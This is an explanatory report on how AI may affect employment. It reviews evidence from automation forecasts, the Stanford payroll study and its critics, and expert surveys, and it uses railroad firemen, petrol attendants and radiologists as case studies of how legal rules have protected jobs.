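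A presentation by the Technequality project describes how Frey and Osborne estimated the share of jobs that could be automated. At a seminar with machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not with the technology of the day, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine O*NET ratings that represented three bottlenecks to automation. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Those above 70 percent accounted for 47 percent of jobs.

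The 47 percent is therefore the share of workers in occupations that resemble those the researchers thought a machine could do. It does not account for whether employers would find the machines worth buying, and the researchers gave the timescale only as "perhaps a decade or two". The figure also depends heavily on the 70 labels. Bessen pointed out in 2016 that none of the 37 occupations labelled as automatable, which included accountants, loan officers and couriers, had yet been completely automated.

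Broady and colleagues argue that AI has since narrowed all three bottlenecks. Their examples are more convincing for writing and conversation than for physical work, where they cite a four-legged robot that plays badminton. This uneven progress has reversed part of Frey and Osborne's forecast, which gave roofers a 90 percent probability of automation and writers 4 percent. Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues later used 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot to score how well AI can help with or do an occupation's work. Writers scored 0.45 and roofers 0.01.

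The Chicago Fed paper compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with changes in employment and pay from 2019 to 2024. The medians below are calculated from its figures for individual occupations.

| Risk according to Frey and Osborne | Occupations | Average change in employment | Median change in employment | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | +26% |
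| Moderate (30% to 70%) | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | +21% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | +22% |

Low-risk occupations did better than the others, as the forecast implied, but high-risk ones did no worse than moderate-risk ones. Individual predictions ranged from good to very poor. The forecast gave telemarketers a 99 percent probability of automation, and their number fell by 51 percent. It gave fashion and other models a 98 percent probability, and their number rose by 131 percent.

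The averages appear to count every occupation equally, regardless of size, so such outliers affect them strongly. Without the models, the high-risk group shrank by about 6 percent. The median low-risk occupation hardly grew, and much of the group's average growth came from a few large increases, such as 55 percent for prosthodontists, a small dental specialty.

The sample of 70 occupations also leaves out those with middling Copilot scores, because it was drawn from the 80 with the highest and lowest scores. The period includes the pandemic, which closed restaurants and hotels for reasons unrelated to automation, and Broady and her colleagues do not claim that machines caused any of the changes. Pay rose roughly in line with inflation in all three groups, which is little evidence for or against an effect of automation.

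Employment rose by 4 percent in the occupations with the highest Copilot scores and fell by about 1 percent in those with the lowest. More than half of the period came before ChatGPT, so these figures are little evidence of how AI will affect employment.

The comparison shows that a high probability of automation is a poor guide to what will happen to an occupation over five years. It cannot show whether machines could have done the work, because it measures only employment. Frey and Osborne never predicted that 47 percent of jobs would be gone by 2024.

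### Horses and human cognition

Bessen thinks this history should reassure people about AI, according to Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*. The usual reply is that horses also kept their work through earlier technological changes, until engines replaced them.

In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. New technology increased the demand for horses for most of the nineteenth century. Railways, for example, needed horses to haul goods to and from stations. But that trend was a poor guide to what followed. Engines became able to do nearly everything that horses did, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

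Comparative advantage did not stop engines from displacing horses. Horses presumably always had some task, such as pulling a light cart, where their disadvantage against engines was smallest. But once engines were cheap, that work was worth less than the horse's feed. Most remaining horses are kept for riding and racing, where people want a horse and not just transport.

Unlike horses, people own property, spend money and vote, so they can pay for services performed by humans, reserve work for themselves by law or redistribute income from machines. These powers may protect their incomes better than their jobs, and may not be permanent. Autor and Thompson fear that a democracy might not last if most of its citizens no longer seemed to contribute through work.

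People can also learn new kinds of work, while horses could do little besides pull and carry. Gates expects AI to make this difference matter less, because earlier machines left human cognition scarce and AI may not.

Calculators and computers took over mental work long before modern AI, and machines sometimes replaced skilled work first. Autor and Thompson note that factories quickly ruined skilled hand-loom weavers after 1815, and that working-class living standards began to improve only after five decades of rising productivity.

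Some people think AI differs from earlier tools mainly in its ability to learn from experience. Before AI, the main "tools" that could do this were work animals. Much of the new work since 1940 has probably been work that nobody could write out as instructions for a machine. No past machine could take over old work and also learn the new work that followed.

Autor and Thompson still do not conclude that people will run out of things to do. They reject what they call the "lump of expertise fallacy", the belief that there is only so much new expertise to master, and note that few farmers in 1900 could have imagined millions of software engineers. This is a fair warning against assuming that new work won't appear because we can't imagine it, but the disagreement about AI is mostly about whether people or machines will do that work.

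Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports a May poll of economists on the claim that AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. With answers weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds of the economists were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than a tenth agreed. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

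## What employment data show and forecasters expect

Employment data can show whether AI has begun to displace people, but they reflect only the systems employers have used so far. The most widely discussed figures come from a Stanford University paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It found no widespread job losses through June 2026, but a growing shortfall of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

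### The Stanford payroll study

The data come from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* and compared how employment changed for workers of different ages in each group after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

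Total employment at these firms rose about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4 percent, which is slower growth but not large-scale displacement.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew about 10 percent in the same exposed occupations.

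The gap for young workers has widened to 19 percent, from 15 percent in the data through July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper gave 13 and 16 percent as their main results, but those figures were adjusted for changes at each firm, so they are not comparable with the 19 percent.

Since 2022, firms have hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations. Layoffs and resignations do not explain the gap, because these workers, like most others, have become less likely to leave their jobs.

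The decline also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether users hand a task over or work on it with Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users often hand tasks over, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly work with Claude. Employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in occupations with more of this collaborative use than in others.

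AI has hardly affected pay. Base salaries followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at replacing codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures. A new accounting graduate has plenty of this knowledge but has not yet learned which clients tend to hide their losses. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge. But these occupations also employ many graduates, and the pattern is no longer statistically significant once the economists adjust for that.

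### What a gap of 19 percent means

The 19 percent gap measures how far employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell short of what it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones. It is not the share who lost their jobs. In the study's proportions, a group of 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 would include 570 in the more exposed occupations and 430 in the less exposed ones. By June 2026, the numbers would be about 507 and 473. The less exposed occupations grew by 10 percent, and the same growth would have brought the more exposed ones to 627. They are 120 short of that, or 19 percent, but employ only 63 fewer young workers than in 2022. Total employment in the group fell from 1,000 to 980.

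A gap like this can open without any loss of employment. If 60 of the 570 had taken less exposed jobs instead and nothing else had changed, the two groups would have 510 and 490 workers. The same calculation would then give a gap of more than 21 percent, with all 1,000 people still employed. In the real data, young people did fall behind, because their total employment fell slightly while that of every older group grew. But their gains in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in the exposed ones.

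Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a shortfall of 120 for every 1,000 of them is less than 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. This is why the shortfall is barely visible in national totals.

### Interest rates and timing

The main challenge to an AI explanation comes from *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), in which two Google economists argue that the decline began too early. They examined more than 238 million American job advertisements and found that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, over six months before ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, in its steepest series of increases in four decades. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to the cost of capital. These industries employ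 about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed.

They also doubt that companies could have replaced people so quickly. Almost half the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for large companies. In late 2023, fewer than 6 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI to produce goods or services.

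A general slowdown in hiring would also shrink the youngest age group most in the statistics. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hired and dismissed nobody for a year, its group aged 22 to 25 would shrink by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would join. Older groups would also lose their oldest members, but younger colleagues would age into the group and replace them. This could explain the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations if hiring slowed more in the exposed ones, as the job advertisements suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in occupations that employ few graduates, where people start work at more varied ages.

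Google sells AI and so has an interest in the answer, but economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reached a similar conclusion. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) reports that advertisements for exposed occupations began falling behind those for other occupations before ChatGPT's release, and that the gap stopped growing after 2023. Advertisements for junior and senior posts in the exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. The two studies measured exposure differently but got their job advertisements from the same supplier, so they are not fully independent. A Swedish study described in ProMarket used vacancies from the public employment service's website. Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates seven months before ChatGPT's release, and the study found little evidence that ChatGPT affected vacancies.

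In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. When they adjust for this sensitivity, the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, only shrinks from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies and banks.

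The Stanford economists concede that other causes probably explain at least some of the fall before 2024, because the decline becomes notable only in that year when they adjust for changes in each firm's total employment. A start in 2024 would make an AI explanation more plausible, because by then the models were better and more firms used them. But in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they report that these adjusted estimates became more sensitive to the choice of method after they improved their data.

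Their strongest argument is that the employment gap kept widening after interest rates had stabilized and begun to fall. But this could also happen if hiring had dropped once and stayed low. If employers cut their hiring of 22-year-olds by a fifth at the start of 2023, and everyone they hire stays, the group aged 22 to 25 is 5 percent smaller after one year, because only one of its four years of recruits is affected. It is 10 percent smaller after two years and 20 percent smaller after four. An employment gap that widens until 2026 is therefore compatible with a gap in job advertisements that stopped growing after 2023. If the employment gap is still widening in 2028, the interest rates of 2022 will be a much less likely cause.

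Other evidence points towards AI. The decline is sharpest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19 percent for the most exposed fifth of occupations, and it persists even without technology firms and computer occupations. The end of a pandemic boom explains only part of the decline, because exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the others up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30.

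### Education and the national surveys

Adjusting for education weakens the Stanford result more than adjusting for interest rates does. When the economists account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points and is only marginally significant. In a sample starting in 2021, the same adjustment shrinks the decline from 19 to 6 points, and it is no longer significant.

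It is unclear which figure is better. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or demand for them fell for other reasons unrelated to AI, the adjustment rightly removes that effect. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

The sample may also not represent the country, since it has too many large firms and exposed occupations and too few shops and restaurants. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey covers the whole economy but so far allows a comparison only up to 2024. From 2022 to 2024, it shows young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations falling behind those in the least exposed fifth by 2 percentage points, compared with 13 in the ADP data. Recent changes in how the bureau weights its responses may explain some of the difference.

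The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. Their results differ most for education, health care and public administration, where the national survey shows that young people's employment grew about 25 points *more* in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Some young people whom offices did not hire may have found similar work in schools, hospitals and government.

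The survey cannot show that licensing laws explain the results for health care and education, although both also have unusually many licensed workers. Demand for health care was already growing, and the hospital workers whose jobs are exposed to AI include billing clerks and receptionists, who usually need no licence.

To isolate the effect of a licence, researchers would have to compare licensed and unlicensed occupations with equal exposure to AI, similar education and similar growth in demand. The main comparisons in the Stanford paper adjust for interest rates, education and remote work, but not for licences. A better test would compare states that license an occupation with states that do not, because the work and its exposure to AI would be almost the same in both.

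### Unemployment and layoffs

Unemployment figures show little sign of displacement by AI. According to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth.

Recent graduates' unemployment rate reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined whether their unemployment jumped in summer 2026, when a new class entered the labour market and AI was in wider use at work. The paper found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree, even when it counted people who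 wanted a job but had stopped looking.

A rise in unemployment that affects all young people is harder to blame on AI, which should hurt graduates more. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* reports that employment rates have lagged among young adults at every level of education. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) explains this pattern by low hiring and low firing, which protect people who have jobs and shut out those who need a first one. But the same bank's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the increase in young people's unemployment in the bank's district to job demand related to AI.

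Estimated job losses from AI are still small. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Goldman Sachs estimated AI-exposed occupations were losing 11,000 jobs a month, down from 16,000 in March. At that rate, losses would total 132,000 a year, less than a tenth of a percent of American employment. The improvement since March came from hiring for data centres, not from office work.

Some companies have blamed AI for layoffs, but SIEPR advises treating these claims with caution. A firm may be cutting staff to pay for its AI investments, or because it hired too many people during the pandemic. Personnel managers say AI's effects appear more in jobs that companies combine or never fill, which layoff counts don't include.

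Employers report little change. In the Census Bureau's survey, about 20 percent of firms use AI and only 5 percent report any effect on employment, with as many gains as losses. One study found that employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10 percent over the next two years. Firms that are already growing may be more likely to adopt AI, so this does not show that AI creates jobs.

### Evidence from other countries

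The pattern in France is similar to the Stanford one. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, the country's central bank, found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. The Banque de France post also found that fewer contracts are ending, and that total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

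Remote work complicates the French result as it does the American one. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links a 28 percent fall in junior hiring for office jobs to automation, on the grounds that jobs people can do remotely are also easier to automate. But remote work may also make firms prefer experienced people whether or not they use AI, because new employees learn less from colleagues they seldom meet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed occupations declined even where remote work is not practical, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation in the United States.

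Humlum and Vestergaard compared Danish workplaces that had adopted AI with those that had not, and found no effect on earnings or hours, according to Iscenko and Curto Millet. Young people's employment in exposed occupations declined in Denmark, as in the United States, but AI adoption did not explain the decline. Comparing workplaces is a more direct test than comparing occupations, although it could miss an effect if firms hire fewer juniors because they expect to use AI later.

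Weak hiring can hurt young people even when AI is not the cause. *The Weakest Link*, a study of young workers in Canada, attributes more than 89 percent of the recent rise in their unemployment to weak hiring and very little to job losses. A fall in hiring with few layoffs is therefore an expected effect of AI, but also of an ordinary slowdown. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, concludes that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment, because firms still make only modest use of it and too little time has passed.

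### What these data can show about near-total automation

The data are good evidence against the claim that AI has already displaced a large share of workers. They can also be used to test forecasts that give dates. The Stanford gap widened by 4 percentage points between July 2025 and June 2026. At that pace it would reach 50 percent around 2033, later than Amodei's forecast for entry-level office jobs. But the pace could change, and the gap measures a shortfall relative to other young workers, not the number of jobs lost to AI.

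These employment figures provide much less evidence about a future in which AI can do nearly everything. Most American firms did not yet report using AI when researchers collected them, so the lack of job losses partly reflects slow adoption. Steady employment in an occupation may also last only until AI can do the remaining tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues detect an effect by comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones. This method would stop working if AI and robots could do almost all work, because there would be no unaffected group to compare with. If employment fell by 30 percent in every occupation at once, the comparison would show no effect, and only the national totals would reveal the change.

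A widening gap among young office workers would not show that near-total automation is coming. It could later spread to experienced workers and then to manual workers, or stop once AI has taken over the tasks firms used to give to juniors.

### Forecasts of participation in the labour force

Since current data cannot settle the question, forecasts rely on judgement. The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of about eight hours on the survey.

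In one question, respondents forecast the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent in the United States in January 2025. They gave one forecast that reflected everything they expected, and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030.

In the rapid-progress scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave this scenario a probability of 14 percent, moderate progress 47 percent and slow progress 39 percent.

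| Median forecast of participation | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

(A chart in the paper gives 59.1 percent for the economists' rapid forecast for 2030, where the text gives 59.3.)

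The median respondent in every group expects more than half of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. Participation would fall somewhat without AI because the population is ageing. Economists expect 59.2 percent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progresses slowly, 4.2 points more than in the rapid scenario. With about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that difference is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs.

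There is a lot of uncertainty around these medians. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges of forecasts for the rapid scenario, the middle 80 percent for participation in 2050 ran from about 45 to 65 percent. As a group, the economists gave a roughly one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45 percent, which would mean tens of millions fewer workers.

Participation is also an imperfect measure of displacement, because it includes unemployed people who are looking for work. If AI replaced the workers in a tenth of all jobs and they all kept looking for work, the participation rate would not change. The rate also would not show lower pay or moves from office jobs into care work.

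The economists did expect moves of that kind. In the rapid scenario, they forecast that care and service jobs would grow from about 46 percent of the labour force to 57 percent by 2050, skilled trades and industrial jobs would shrink from 13 to 8 percent, and white-collar jobs would stay at about a fifth. That forecast differs from Gates's view that software will displace office workers before robots displace manual ones, though by 2050 robots would have had time to displace manual workers too. Superforecasters expected white-collar jobs to fall to 16 percent, and AI experts expected 18 percent.

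Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about jobs came more from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy than from different views of how capable AI will become. Economists who expected only modest effects on growth often pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Karger and colleagues also reminded respondents that regulation and social norms could delay the use of AI. The forecasts may therefore already allow for laws that reserve work for people, but they don't show how many jobs respondents thought such laws would save.

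These numbers warrant caution. Only about 3 percent of the invited economists and AI experts completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, though Karger and colleagues adjusted for this. The survey also closed months before the release of GPT-6 Astra, so the same people might now think rapid progress more likely. Frey and Osborne's forecast, which also began with expert judgement, poorly predicted which occupations would shrink over five years.

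### Forecasts of jobs and pay

Economists are more confident that AI will affect pay than that it will cause unemployment. Most of those polled in May 2026 were uncertain about unemployment, but more than half agreed that AI would reduce the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers within ten years, according to Chicago Booth Review. Only 13 percent disagreed. Nearly 70 percent thought AI would make the returns to education substantially less certain, which complicates proposals to protect workers by retraining them.

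In a separate survey of more than 100 economists and labour market experts, sponsored by Indeed Hiring Lab, 52 percent expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment over the next year, while 35 percent expected a net gain. A larger share, 57 percent, expected AI to put downward pressure on graduates' wages over the same period, and 34 percent expected this for workers without a degree.

So far the payroll data show the opposite of what was forecast. Young people's employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, while base pay has barely moved. The forecasts may still prove right, because firms often find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to cut salaries. A graduate who takes a worse-paid job in another occupation also earns less, even if salaries in the occupation she hoped to enter stay the same.

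## How many jobs a legal requirement protects

About a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence, but licensing laws would not protect a fifth of all jobs if machines could do the work. A licence usually reserves only particular tasks, so the number of jobs left depends on how long those tasks take and how many customers want the service. Rules that directly set the number of staff can protect much more work.

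### The arithmetic of reserved tasks

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 20 are in licensed occupations. The law requires people to do the tasks that take up 15 percent of those 20 workers' hours, such as approving prescriptions or signing court papers. Machines do everything else, including all the work of the other 80. If demand for the licensed services stays the same, the reserved tasks add up to 20 × 0.15 = 3 full-time jobs, or 9 if lower prices cause demand to triple.

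Demand would have to grow nearly sevenfold (1 ÷ 0.15) to keep all 20 people employed. If the price fell in line with human hours, to 15 percent of its old level, demand would triple at a price elasticity of about 0.58. But licence holders may keep the price higher than that, since nobody else can do the reserved tasks. There would then be fewer than 9 jobs, but they would pay better.

The result depends heavily on the 15 percent figure. If demand stayed the same, a law that reserved half the hours would leave 10 jobs, and one that reserved 1 percent would leave a fifth of a job. The Illinois therapy law, which reserves the conversation with the client, is closer to reserving half the hours, while a law that requires only a signature is closer to reserving 1 percent.

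Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, tried to estimate how far liability and safety limit automation across the American labour market. They split 923 occupations into 2,087 activities and had four language models rate how well AI could do each one and how serious a failure would be. If a failure could lead to serious litigation, they capped the activity's automation index at 0.3, and if it could injure or kill someone, they set the index to zero. They found that data scientists were highly automatable, at about 0.70, while manual trades and high-stakes care were hardly automatable.

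The caps are assumptions, and the second is already too strict, because driverless taxis carry passengers even though a failure could kill them. The ratings came from small models released in 2024. The index is also a poor measure of the number of jobs, because one person can take responsibility for many risky activities.

### Rules that fix the number of staff

When a rule requires staff for each train, flight or checkout, the number of jobs is the staff required for each one multiplied by the number in service. An airline that doubles its flights needs twice as many flight attendants.

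Employers can still save labour by running fewer or larger units. Suppose a Rhode Island grocery store has six self-checkouts and must therefore keep two staffed checkouts open. If faster machines let three self-checkouts serve the same shoppers, the store needs only one staffed checkout.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

American railroads operated under this kind of rule for half a century. On steam locomotives, a fireman tended the boiler fire. Diesel locomotives don't need this work, but most carried a fireman for decades because of union agreements and state laws.

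The main agreement dates from 1937, according to Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), one of the panels that presidents appoint to investigate railroad disputes. The firemen's union and most railroads agreed to put a fireman on nearly every diesel. The railroads probably saw this as a small concession, since the large railroads had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, and six of the nine railroads on the negotiating committee owned no diesels. A new agreement in 1950 kept the rule with a few exceptions.

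Garrett, in *The Administration of the "Full-Crew" Laws in the United States*, counted 22 states with laws on the size of train crews. In Arkansas, a 1907 law required a crew of six on freight trains with more than 25 cars: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. A 1913 law set a similar minimum for crews moving cars in city yards. Steam locomotives needed a fireman anyway, so at first these laws only made railroads hire an extra brakeman or helper, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas noted in *Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railroad Co. v. Hardin* (1967). When diesels arrived, the laws began to protect the fireman's job too.

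The number of firemen fell even though these rules preserved the number per train. Large railroads employed about 60,400 firemen in 1947 and 38,800 in 1960, a fall of 36 percent, according to Yabroff and Kelley's *Employment and Changing Occupational Patterns in the Railroad Industry*, a Labor Department study. The number of engineers, who drove the trains, fell by 37 percent. Passenger trains ran half as many miles, and diesels let one crew haul a longer freight train. Freight ton-miles fell by only 13 percent, while the number of firemen on freight trains outside the yards fell by 46 percent.

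By the late 1950s, the railroads wanted to drop firemen from freight and yard work, arguing that the men who had once loaded wood into locomotives were now "merely dead wood," in the words of the D.C. Circuit in *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & BBR Co* (1967). A presidential commission largely agreed in 1962, but the union did not, and by 1963 a national strike seemed close. Congress ordered binding arbitration by law on August 28, 1963, and the arbitrators issued their award on November 26, according to the National Mediation Board (1964).

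The arbitration award let railroads eliminate 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, and the union could choose which 10 percent to keep. Emergency Board No. 177 (1970) quotes the arbitrators as rejecting the charge that firemen did nothing. Firemen kept a lookout and helped the engineer, for example, but on freight trains a brakeman usually rode in the cab and could do both.

Firemen with two years' service or less received severance pay and had to leave. Those with more than ten years could stay, and so could most of those in between, unless the railroad offered them a comparable job. The Harvard Crimson (1963) reported that only 3,500 of 40,000 firemen would be dismissed. But about 18,000 firemen's jobs disappeared over the next two years, through transfers and departures as well as dismissals.

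The effect is clearest in the rail yards, where the number of engineers hardly changed after 1960. The 1957 and 1967 figures come from Johnson (1972), in *Railroad Technology and Manpower in the 1970's*, and the others from Yabroff and Kelley.

| Year | Yard firemen | Yard engineers | Firemen per 100 engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 21,374 | 19,918 | 107 |
| 1957 | 20,160 | 18,170 | 111 |
| 1960 | 17,969 | 15,803 | 114 |
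| 1967 | 7,447 | 15,579 | 48 |

At the 1960 ratio, the railroads would have employed about 17,700 yard firemen in 1967, so the old rule protected roughly 10,000 jobs in the yards alone. The railroads told Emergency Board No. 177 that they had saved over $1 billion in six years by eliminating firemen's jobs, or about $9,000 a year for each of the 18,000 jobs. That is roughly what it cost them to employ a fireman, so almost the whole wage had been an extra cost of running trains.

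### What the full-crew laws added

The arbitrators ended a rule in the union agreement, so most of these 10,000 jobs had depended on a contract rather than a statute. In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court held that neither the arbitration law nor the award overrode the separate full-crew laws, so a railroad whose contract no longer required a fireman might still need one in Arkansas.

The railroads then challenged the Arkansas laws directly and won in the district court in 1967, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1968. It held that legislators, not judges, should decide whether a larger crew made trains safer and whether the extra safety was worth the cost. The evidence was mixed, and railroad accidents had risen between 1964 and 1966 while crews were shrinking. Arkansas voters had also decisively rejected repeal in a 1958 referendum.

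The wording of full-crew laws limited how many jobs they protected. The Arkansas laws applied only to railroads above a certain length, which exempted all 17 that operated solely within the state. Still, New York railroads claimed that the state's full-crew laws cost them more than $12 million a year, according to the New York Supreme Court (1965).

A state law could also protect jobs after its own repeal. In some states, a full-crew law prevented railroads from removing firemen while the arbitration award allowing their removal was in force. If the state repealed its law after the award expired, railroads could no longer use the award to remove those firemen, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969).

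About 20,000 firemen remained in 1970. Emergency Board No. 177 listed the jobs railroads still had to fill, including firemen on passenger trains and those required by full-crew laws. A 1972 agreement kept firemen in passenger service and as trainee engineers but did not require them on any particular freight or yard job. By 1985 only about 5,000 of the jobs were left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. Emergency Board No. 208 concluded that the fireman's duties had been gone since 1960 and recommended eliminating the remaining jobs as the people in them left.

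The rules therefore gave many firemen time to reach retirement, but they did not preserve the occupation for the next generation. They may also have eliminated some railroad jobs. Between 1947 and 1960 the railroads' share of intercity freight fell from 65 to 44 percent, mostly for reasons unrelated to firemen, such as better roads. But having to pay an unneeded worker on every train would have driven a few more customers to trucks.

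### Petrol attendants

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and Oregon did so in 1951, partly because of the risk of fire. In most other states, self-service spread during the 1970s and 1980s, and attendants nearly disappeared. Federal employment surveys have since shown unusually high concentrations of attendants in New Jersey and Oregon, so the bans preserved an occupation that customers elsewhere were unwilling to pay for.

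Bans on self-service petrol saved fewer jobs than there were attendants, because self-service stations also need staff. The economists Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek compared American stations between 1977 and 1992 and found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than similar full-service stations. By that estimate, a ban saved about two jobs at a station with eight attendants. The difference in staffing may have grown once pumps began to accept cards, since drivers could then buy petrol without dealing with anyone.

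New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol requires an attendant to pump the fuel but sets no limit on how many pumps one attendant may look after. A station can therefore save on wages by letting drivers wait. In 2023 Oregon replaced its ban with a rule closer to a staffing ratio, under which stations in the more populous counties may not have more self-service pumps than staffed ones.

Both states' rules also protect jobs only as long as people buy petrol. Drivers of electric cars plug them in themselves, so attendants will lose work as these cars spread, much as locomotive firemen did when passenger trains stopped running.

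### Radiologists

For years, software has been able to do parts of the work of radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. American licensing laws reserve medical diagnosis for people, so a doctor must generally still read the scan and sign the report, even if software found the tumour first. In Europe, however, a program called ChestLink received certification in 2022 to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist when they show nothing abnormal.

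American law mostly doesn't limit how many scans one doctor may sign for. Federal rules, for example, require doctors who read mammograms to interpret at least 960 every two years but set no maximum. Laboratory rules for cervical smears, however, allow one person to examine no more than 100 slides a day, which ties the number of jobs to the number of tests.

Suppose a radiologist takes ten minutes to read a scan and write the report. She can do 48 in an eight-hour day. If AI drafts the report and she takes two minutes to check it, she can do 240. If she only glances at the draft for ten seconds, she can sign 2,880. A law requiring a radiologist to sign every report could therefore protect anywhere from one job to 60 for every 2,880 scans a day, depending on how long she spends on each.

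Real savings have been much smaller. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) ran a trial with about 80,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. For half of them, AI sorted the images by risk, and only the riskiest went to two readers. This cut readings by 44 percent, and the doctors found slightly more cancers. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so saving labour this way would leave some images unread by a doctor.

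Demand for radiologists has grown since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025.

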